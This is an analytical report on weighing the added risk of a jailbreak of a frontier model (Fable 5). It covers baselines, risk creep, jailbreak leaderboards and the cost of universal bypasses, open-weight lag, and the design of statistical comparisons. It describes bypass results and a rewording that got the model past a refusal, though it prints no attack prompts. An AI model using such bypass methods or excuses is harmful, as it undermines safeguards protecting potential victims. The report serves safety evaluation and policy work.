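An added-risk standard counts only what the bypass adds to what an attacker could already do, while an absolute standard depends on whether the model is dangerous, regardless of what else exists. Anthropic argued from the added-risk standard in June 2026. The official who told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos must go through the government was closer to the absolute standard.

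The best argument for the added-risk standard is that a restriction is certain to deprive defenders of the model but hinders attackers only if they have no substitute. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attempted exploit. If the attackers in such a case have an equivalent tool, restricting the defenders' model leaves the defenders worse off.

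Those who prefer the absolute standard can answer that a second source of dangerous help is still dangerous. It may be cheaper or easier to use, and it will reach people who would never have found the first. Testers could also wrongly conclude that a rival can match a bypassed model, and if the model then helps somebody shut down a hospital network, nobody can undo the harm. The argument for an absolute standard is strongest for the worst outcomes, where even a small chance of error may outweigh what defenders lose when access is restricted. It is weak for routine vulnerability work, because the same standard would also rule out many tools that security teams use every day.

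Developers faced a similar choice when they wrote their safety policies. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, describes two ways to choose a baseline. A developer can fix its standard at one date, such as 2023, and never adjust it, or it can assess marginal risk, meaning what its model adds to whatever is available at the time. A standard fixed at one date is still a comparison, but like an absolute standard, it does not change when a rival releases a new model.

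The Forum sees drawbacks in both a fixed standard and a comparison with the present. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. It also doesn't account for changes in threats that are unrelated to AI. In the policies current in June 2025, which the companies have since revised, most members used the present as their baseline. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools could not achieve, Microsoft's comparison explicitly included open-weight models, and Amazon's covered public research and existing tools. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline, but only for its first assessment of a model, before it considered safeguards.

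### Can the baseline rise without anyone deciding that it should?

Marginal assessment has a flaw that the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 10%, and a developer may release a model if it raises that chance by no more than five percentage points over what is already available. If five developers in turn release models that each add four points, every release passes, but the chance triples to 30%, a level that nobody approved. Bypasses can accumulate in the same way. If one developer leaves a bypass open because it helps attackers only slightly, the next developer can count that help as part of the baseline.

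Some of the 2025 policies limited how far developers could loosen their safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm rigorously that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the adjustment and stay more protective than that competitor. Anthropic likewise promised to remain more conservative than any developer whose conduct it cited. The duty to announce matters most, because it lets outsiders criticise a change they might otherwise not notice. The promise to stay more protective than a competitor is weaker than it sounds, because the minimum it requires falls if the competitor's safeguards get worse.

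Developers outside the Forum have not made these promises. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI and its regulation, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, with no commonly adopted standards. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote that the US government's new voluntary review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models. A single open-weight release can permanently raise the baseline of what any attacker can do without the bypass.

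A government could try to slow this by restricting open-weight releases, though it has little power over foreign developers. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a statement urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign, and days later Amodei disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

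Withdrawing one model probably does little if equivalents remain, which is the usual reply to the rising-baseline objection. But each of ten developers could say this about its own model and be right, even if withdrawing all ten models together would deny attackers a great deal. The reply is therefore a good reason not to single out one company in an emergency, but not a good reason to let the least careful developer set the general level of risk.

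An assessor could meet part of the objection by reporting the gain twice, once against what is available today and once against what was available on a fixed earlier date. The first figure helps to predict what a restriction would achieve now. If the difference between the two widened, regulators could see how far the baseline had moved and decide whether to accept the change. The Forum suggests that developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the industry's current level and share enough about them for others to check. That would stop one company from falling behind the rest, but it would not reverse a rise in the baseline that has already happened.

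### How well other models resist bypasses

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the testing organisation that Gleave runs, compared the safeguards of four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 building blocks for bypasses, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. They tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

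Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in one area, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them, so a bypass could count as universal even if it worked in only one of the five areas.

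| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | At least $14,200 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | At least $14,200 (estimate) |

The last two prices are statistical lower bounds. The researchers derived them from the run of failures, much as testers derive an upper limit on the success rate of a bypass they cannot reproduce. These prices do not show that a universal bypass exists, or that an attacker using a different method would have to pay as much.

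The low average prices can also mislead, because they are the money spent divided by the number of bypasses found. By that measure, Grok's cyber safeguards cost $24 to break, according to FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But many of the bypasses were close variants of each other, and an attacker who wants to rely on one must also pay to confirm that it works consistently. After adjusting for both, Timm and colleagues put the cyber figure at $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, since it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

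The main limitation for the baseline is that the researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. A cheap bypass of Grok 4.5 shows that Grok will attempt a forbidden task, but not that it can do what a bypassed Fable 5 can. The researchers also did not give the models tools, let them work through a long attack, or test methods that adjust an attack based on the target's replies, which can be the most effective against strong safeguards. Weakness in one area may not carry over to another, since the random search found no universal bypass for biology on any of the four models.

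Fable's clean result is compatible with Amazon's finding. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, and was looking for universal bypasses. The bypass Amazon found was narrow, according to Anthropic.

A later comparison shows smaller differences and no perfect scores. Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to break AI models, publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, updated on 2 December 2026. In a competition from 16 to 27 November, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, across 24 models. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 attempts on average to break the first and about nine to break the second. In separate tests of the newest models, using requests about chemical and biological weapons, 1.4% of chemical and 2.9% of biological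 attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

A single success in Gray Swan's figures is a much lower bar than a universal bypass in FAR.AI's, so the two sets cannot be combined. Still, they suggest that an attacker who turns to other models would need far more time and money to break some than others.

### Should weak safeguards elsewhere excuse a bypass?

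*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the field's security depends greatly on its weakest capable models, because an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. A developer whose safeguard was bypassed could use this to argue that repairing Fable 5 protects nobody if Grok 4.5 costs $58 to break.

That defence can be circular if the baseline includes other developers' faults. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, each with a known bypass. If each company may count the other's bypassed model as something attackers already have, neither bypass adds anything and neither company has to act. But if both companies fixed their bypasses, attackers would lose the capability altogether.

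These faults may also be short-lived, unlike an open-weight release. FAR.AI says known defences exist for every weakness it found, and it sent its full results to the developers before publication. If a rival works as quickly as Anthropic did on Fable 5, a bypass that counts towards the baseline today may be fixed by next month, so a decision that relies on it needs an early review.

It seems reasonable to count a rival model with a known bypass as an option attackers already have only if testers have shown that the bypass still works and that the model completes the same task. Even then, the rival's weakness matters only for deciding whether withdrawing the first model would hinder attackers now. It doesn't justify leaving the first model's safeguard unrepaired, since a repair usually burdens defenders far less than a withdrawal.

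### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models are the more permanent part of the baseline, and AISI's July study shows how fast they are improving. AISI compared two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

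AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The longer tests are weaker evidence because there were fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Evidence since then is mixed. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These scores were Z.ai's own. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, but by October anyone could download the model, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. The Decoder's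 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. The lag therefore appears to be short for finding flaws and longer for turning them into attacks.

A restriction can keep a capability from attackers only until an open-weight model offers it too. The time left is roughly the lag between closed and open-weight models minus the time since closed models first had the capability. Mythos-class abilities first appeared in April 2026, so by the suspension in mid-June about two months of the 4 to 7 month lag had passed, leaving two to five. No time was left for capabilities that closed models already had in February, such as the short tasks on which GLM-5.2 caught up. The capability that a bypass unblocks may be much older than the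 model itself, and the capability's age determines the time left. If Anthropic was right that other public models could already produce what Amazon obtained, restricting Fable 5 for that reason was useless from the first day.

Where some time remains, its value depends on how defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as a chance for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the same safeguards. The directive of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from the defenders in Project Glasswing as well, so for two weeks they could not prepare with it.

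## Testing whether a capability is specific to one model

A written baseline lists the models an attacker could already use. The most direct way to test whether those models can do what the bypassed model did is to give them all the same tasks and count the successes. Anthropic compared models on the results in Amazon's report, and its findings are the main evidence that the Fable 5 bypass gave attackers little new capability. The company published much less about its method than about its conclusions.

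### Turning the report into a test

Testers first turn each result in the report into a task whose success they can check. For example, they can give the model a program with a documented flaw and count a success only if the model identifies that flaw. Asking a model to find security problems in some code is a poor task, because graders can disagree about what counts as a problem. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how existing benchmarks check exploit code. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a flaw and must write code that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired version. In ExploitGym, the model must obtain a secret string by running its own code on the target.

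Small gaps in a test's rules can hide differences between models. According to Epoch AI, the CyberGym instructions do not make it very clear that the model must use the flaw described, and leading models can crash the program in some way at least 95% of the time.

Testers should then add harder tasks of the same kind. The people who found the bypass may have stopped before reaching the technique's limit, so their report shows only the minimum it can do. If the report contains an exploit for a simple flaw, a harder version might use a larger program, an unpublished flaw, or a target with its standard protections switched on. If every model passes the original task but only the bypassed one passes the harder versions, testing only the original task would miss the whole gain. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the same practice in ordinary capability testing,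 where developers write harder variants when a test no longer distinguishes between models.

Before anyone sees a result, the testers should write down the prompts, the tools, the computing budget, the number of runs and the rule for success. Otherwise someone who dislikes the outcome can reword the prompts or add runs until it changes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per short task to compare models over time. It acknowledged that this limit understates what the models can do, and that recent models benefit most from a higher one. A low budget can therefore hide one model's real lead over another, so it seems sensible to test at two budgets, both chosen in advance.

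The testers must also decide whether to measure success over single or repeated attempts. AISI usually reports the average success rate of a single attempt, whereas OpenAI reports some of its cyber scores as the chance of at least one success in 12 or 16 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The repeated-attempt score is more relevant if an attacker can privately check whether an answer works, and the single-attempt score is more relevant if a failed attempt would alert the victim.

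When graders have to judge whether an answer succeeds, they should not know which model produced it. Someone else can remove the models' names and any telltale formatting, then shuffle the answers. Otherwise, a grader who works for the developer might accept a vague answer from a rival model, since the developer's case improves whenever a rival succeeds.

### Four test conditions

Each task should be run under four conditions:

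- (a) the target model with the bypass
- (b) the target model in normal use, with its safeguards working
- (c) the target model with its safeguards removed
- (d) the comparison models, as the public can use them

Usually only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can run condition c. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for this purpose. For cyber tasks on Fable 5, Mythos 5 is close to such a version, because it is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

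Evaluators can use the differences between the conditions to answer separate questions. In the invented example below, the success rates are 45% for a, 5% for b, 70% for c and 40% for d.

| Contrast | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| a minus d | The capability gain: what the bypass adds to what other models offer | 5 points |
| c minus d | The target's lead over other models | 30 points |
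| c minus a | What the safeguards still withhold despite the bypass | 25 points |
| a minus b | The effect of the bypass on the target | 40 points |

A demonstration that compares only the target before and after the bypass measures a − b. In the example, the success rate rises from 5% to 45%, but an attacker who already has the best comparison model gains only five percentage points. This gain (a − d) equals the target's full lead over the comparison model (c − d) minus what the safeguards still withhold (c − a). A better bypass could increase the gain on these tasks, but not beyond the full lead of 30 points.

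Much of the argument in June 2026 was about which of these differences mattered. Anthropic relied on a minus d, while the official who told Axios that no other model on the market surpassed Mythos was talking about c minus d. Both could have been right. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. On CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks that a model must complete from start to finish, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and the publicly available Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, according to Anthropic figures collected by Epoch AI. That lead of about 20 points on hard tasks doesn't depend on how much was gained from Amazon's technique.

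Condition b is hard to score for Fable 5 because blocked requests can pass to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes how Vals AI, a benchmarking company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when those refusals counted as failures. Testers should report condition b both with blocks counted as failures, to show what the safeguards stopped, and with the fallback included, to show what help the user received in the end. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws as Fable 5. If so, a user whose blocked request passed to Opus 4.8 may have lost very little.

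A bypass can leave a model's capabilities mostly intact, so c minus a is not always large. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied 28 bypasses to five Claude models on multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology, and took the best result from ten ways of prompting for each bypass. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. With the strongest bypass, Opus 4.6 lost 2%. Most of the bypasses disguised the request with a cipher, and weaker models did badly partly because they could not decode it.

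Amazon's technique used ordinary requests about code, so Fable 5 probably lost little performance on the tasks the technique unblocked. However, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% in preliminary tests on a task that required the model to act over several steps. A complete cyberattack is more like that task than like a multiple-choice question, so testers have to measure c minus a on the kind of work that concerns them.

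In condition d, a refusal counts as a failure, because the public gets nothing from it. Testers should still record refusals separately from wrong answers, since a model that refuses may well be able to do the task. They also need a rule for combining the scores of several comparison models. An attacker will choose the best model, but the best score in a small test is partly luck. If eight models each succeed half the time and each gets ten runs, the highest score will average about seven out of ten. Testers can correct for this by picking the strongest comparison model in a first round, then testing it again and counting only the second round.

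### What Anthropic tested

On 30 June, Anthropic reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It also reported that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The eight models it named were those three plus Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

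The claim about finding flaws is the weaker of the two. Anthropic said "many" models could do it, so some of those tested may have been unable to, and it did not list Haiku 4.5 among those that did. This is a little surprising, because people usually think finding flaws is the more widespread skill. The models may have been given a description of the flaw before they wrote the exploit, which could explain the difference, but Anthropic did not say.

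The comparison is between conditions a and d. For condition a, Anthropic had the output in Amazon's report. It did not say whether it also ran Fable 5 repeatedly with the technique to learn how often it worked. For condition d, it had the named models. Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass, as condition d requires, but it did not repeat this for the exploit demonstration in its later post. Five of the eight models are Anthropic's own, so the company could have used versions without their normal safeguards. Nothing suggests that it did, but its account does not rule this out.

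Anthropic gave no result for Mythos 5 on these tasks, so readers can calculate neither the target's lead nor what the safeguards still withheld. It also left out:

- how many vulnerabilities there were, and how many each model found
- how many times each model tried, and with what prompts, tools and budget
- what counted as the same demonstration, who decided, and whether they knew which model they were grading

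Readers can learn very little about reliability from "could" without the number of attempts. If Fable 5 succeeded on the first attempt and the other models needed dozens, the bypass would have saved an attacker some effort.

Anthropic also wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. The published comparison can't establish that, because it used only the tasks in the report. Testing the claim would require giving the bypassed Fable 5 tasks on which Mythos 5 succeeds and the comparison models fail. Anthropic may have done this privately during its two weeks of work with the government and Amazon.

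The comparison is still fairly persuasive for the output Amazon obtained. If a model as small as Haiku 4.5 produced the exploit demonstration, the task was probably easy, and more runs would likely confirm that several models can do it.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No outside group appears to have published a repeat of Anthropic's comparison. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but that does not show whether other models can do the same work. Moussouris read Amazon's report and judged what the output was good for, but she did not say she had rerun it. She wrote that the security professionals who signed the open letter wanted the government's analysis re-examined.

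The security newsletter Resilient Cyber probably attributed Anthropic's test results to Amazon. It said Amazon had found the same behaviour in every leading model it tried, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Amazon's own, but Anthropic described the testing as its own and named the same two OpenAI models. A separate test by Amazon, which reported the fault, would be valuable confirmation.

The Amazon researchers may nevertheless have covered all four conditions in their original work. According to Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), they gave the same requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code (condition b) but complied when they reworded it (condition a). Mythos would serve as condition c and Opus as condition d. The passage includes no refusals by Mythos or Opus, but it omits their scores and the model versions used. Willison also quotes Moussouris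 telling *The Atlantic* that some of the code was deliberately insecure. Planted flaws are often easier to find than flaws in real software, so even the full results might be weak evidence of how the models would perform on harder work.

Other evidence fits Anthropic's claim about finding flaws, without testing it directly. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had. Companies that used Mythos Preview did report a huge rise in the flaws they found, but they had also begun to spend far more on looking. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at developing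 exploits, while its lead in finding flaws was uncertain. One would therefore most expect a Mythos-class model to stand out on the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, but every model in Anthropic's test reproduced it.

### A task that did separate models

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network allows a more demanding comparison. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials and move between machines to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones, and the models use a standard set of hacking tools in a simple agent program with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Success is easy to check, and a failed run still shows how far the model got.

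AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that by the end of the month GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack, in 2 of 10 runs. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

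Anthropic had improved Mythos between the two tests without changing its name, and Epoch AI traces part of the public disagreement about the model to this. Some people compared GPT-5.5 with the early version, which was about equally good, while others were thinking of the stronger one that Anthropic supplied to its partners. Anyone comparing models should therefore record the date and each model's exact version.

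The newer version also finished AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which no other model had done. This is much better evidence that a capability is specific to one model than anything in the reports on Amazon's bypass. But the networks were undefended, triggering an alarm carried no penalty, and AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

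### Is six out of ten better than three out of ten?

In the May results, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, but ten runs each can't establish that Mythos Preview is better. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, two equally good models would show a difference at least this large by chance about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37), given nine successes in total. Researchers usually require a probability below 5% before they call a difference statistically significant. With GPT-5.5 at three successes, Mythos Preview would have needed nine to meet that threshold.

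The April result has the same weakness if only the two best models are compared. Mythos Preview's three successes against Opus 4.6's none give p ≈ 0.21. But AISI had also run five other earlier models with the full budget, and together with Opus 4.6 they had made 40 attempts without finishing once. Three successes in 10 attempts against none in 40 would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier models as a group, but it doesn't show that it was better than Opus 4.6 in particular. The average number of steps also favors Mythos Preview and uses more of the information in each run, but testing that difference would require the results of the individual runs.

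A test this small will usually miss even a large difference. A test's "power" is its chance of detecting a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that several popular language benchmarks had become too small to measure further progress by the best models. Suppose the true success rate is 60% for the newer Mythos Preview and 30% for GPT-5.5. With ten runs each, Fisher's test would detect the difference in only about one experiment in eight. Testers would need 40 to 50 runs per model to detect it in four out of five experiments.

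Larger benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, points out that a two-point gap on a test with a few thousand questions is often small enough to be due to chance. Many developers still publish such scores without a margin of error.

### Showing that another model is just as good

A developer in Anthropic's position wants to show that there is no important difference between the target and the comparison models. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a very small test could miss an important one.

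In a hypothetical test, the bypassed target succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and the best comparison model in 15 of 20. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.41, so the difference is not significant. But the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to +38 percentage points. The test is too small to show whether the target is slightly worse than the comparison model or as much as 38 points better, which would be a serious gain for an attacker.

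To show that two models are close enough, the testers must first decide how large a difference would matter, and then collect enough runs to rule out anything larger. Say they choose 10 points and expect both models to succeed about 80% of the time. They accept a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a comparison model that is really 10 points worse, and they want an 80% chance of clearing one that is equally good. The number of runs needed for each model is

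n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 198,

or about 200. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% chance, while the middle bracket reflects how much the results vary from run to run. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, a margin of 5 points would take about 800 runs. With only 20 runs per model, the testers could expect to rule out nothing smaller than a 31-point shortfall.

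These numbers are right only if the runs are independent. Repeated runs on one task usually aren't, since a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, then 200 runs spread evenly over 20 tasks give about as much information as 54 independent runs. This is why the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) counts independent questions. Testers learn more from a few runs on each of many tasks than from many runs on a few tasks. They should also compare the models task by task, so that a hard task counts against both. Finding enough tasks can be difficult when the bypass is narrow, because it may unblock only a handful.

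Testing an easy task takes fewer runs. If a comparison model succeeds 29 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 90%, and therefore that it is at most about 10 points worse than any target model. If the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report was as easy as Anthropic's results suggest, Anthropic could have made its claim far stronger by publishing 29 consecutive successes for one of the eight models. Others could have checked that result, although it would have settled the question only for the original task.

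There is no agreed figure for how large a difference matters. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) found that companies' safety policies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to attackers and let the developer judge how much that is. Ten points is a reasonable margin for routine work such as finding known flaws, but it would be too large for an attack on a power grid, where a few extra successes could do enormous damage.

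A small test will rarely find a significant difference between models, so it favours the developer if officials have to prove that the target is better, but favours restriction if the developer has to prove that other models are nearly as good. Putting the burden of proof on the developer seems fairer when it claims that its model adds nothing, since it has the model, the transcripts and the money to run the test. One long attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so 200 runs would cost about $17,000. Tasks like Amazon's should cost far less.

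A stronger objection is that no developer could design and run such a test in the 90 minutes that Anthropic's source says the company had on 12 June. But Anthropic published its comparison 18 days later, and 18 days was probably enough for several hundred runs on short tasks.

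## Errors that distort comparisons between models

Extra runs reduce the effect of chance on a comparison, but they can't correct a test that favours one of the models. If the comparison models refused half the tasks, or if somebody told them where to find the flaw, 200 runs will give a precise but wrong result. Some errors exaggerate the target's lead over other models and so strengthen the case for restriction, while others hide a real lead. Scoring errors can do either.

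### Refusals counted as inability

A comparison model that refuses a task usually scores zero on it, even if it could do the work. An attacker might get the answer by rewording the request, or by downloading a copy of an open-weight model with its refusal training removed. Treating refusals as inability therefore exaggerates the target's lead. The error is largest when testers remove the target's safeguards but leave the other models' in place, because part of the measured lead is then a difference in safeguards.

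An average over many subjects can hide the distortion caused by counting refusals as failures. In Vals AI's tests of Fable 5, counting them this way lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, but it moved the model from second place to 94th on graduate-level science questions. Anyone who compared models on those questions alone would have mistaken one of the strongest available for a mediocre one.

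Refusals appear in the data as a cluster of failures on sensitive subjects by a model that handles equally hard tasks on other subjects. Testers can repeat the refused tasks on a version with fewer safeguards, if the developer will supply one. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI gave it both a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the final version. A company testing a rival's model rarely gets such access, but it can report a range. If a model succeeds on 9 of 20 tasks, fails 5 and refuses 6, its success rate without refusals would be between 45% and 75%.

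### Unequal elicitation

Testers seldom know every model equally well. A developer may have spent months learning how to prompt its own model and an afternoon on a rival's. Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, retries and computing budget. If the model being assessed gets more elicitation than the models it is compared with, it will appear further ahead than it is.

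Much of the difference between models' scores can come from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The first harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The second preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness, far above its best result on the first.

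Comparing two models on different harnesses can be badly misleading. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol had played on the minimal harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's own coverage, gives Astra's score on the minimal harness as 62.7%, which reduces its lead from 92 points to 55.

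Other models also improved with a better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's earlier reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% but cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

The harness also affects how well models find software flaws, and weaker models seem to gain the most from a good one. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) first gave four models a bare instruction to look for vulnerabilities in a real product's code, then added detailed guidance and a map of how the code's functions connect. The severity-weighted yield of flaws rose by 86% for Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, by 36% for GLM-5.1 and by 20% for the low-cost Composer-2.5.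 It rose by only 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, which is within the normal variation between runs. These figures are averages of two runs on one codebase, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the same pattern appeared on part of a second benchmark.

If that pattern is general, a comparison can be unfair even when all models are treated identically. A bare prompt lowers the strongest model's results a little and the weaker models' results a lot, so it exaggerates the strongest model's advantage. Human help can also distort a comparison. Security companies that tested Mythos-class models got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). If a company gives an expert partner to its target model but not to the comparison models, part of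 the measured difference is due to the expert.

Transcripts often show signs of poor elicitation, such as models running out of budget, repeating what they have already tried, or losing marks for formatting. Scores that jump when a setting changes are another sign. Testers can run every model twice, once on a common harness and once on the best harness available for it, with the same number of hours spent tuning each. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. The best-harness result matters more for deciding what attackers can already do, since they can use any public harness.

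### Tasks that every model passes

Models that can all do a task get the same score on it, however much they differ on harder work. Epoch AI found that early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were misleading for this reason. The two models looked about equal because their scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the maximum. Newer tests showed a difference between them. ExploitBench asks models to write exploits for 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to the LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Mythos took full control of the system on 16 to 18 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

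Models soon master even hard tests. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Willison. The highest achievable score on a benchmark can also be well below 100% because some of its tasks are impossible. Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum on ExploitGym, since many of the vulnerabilities it includes probably can't lead to a full exploit.

Testers can guard against this error by including a model they know is much weaker. If the weaker model also passes, the task is too easy to show whether the target model is more capable than the others, and testers need harder versions before they can conclude that it isn't.

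### Hints, and the attempts to reproduce Mythos's findings

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described several flaws the model had found, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Within weeks, several groups had tried to find the same flaws with public models. Their results ranged from complete success to complete failure, partly because they gave the models very different amounts of help.

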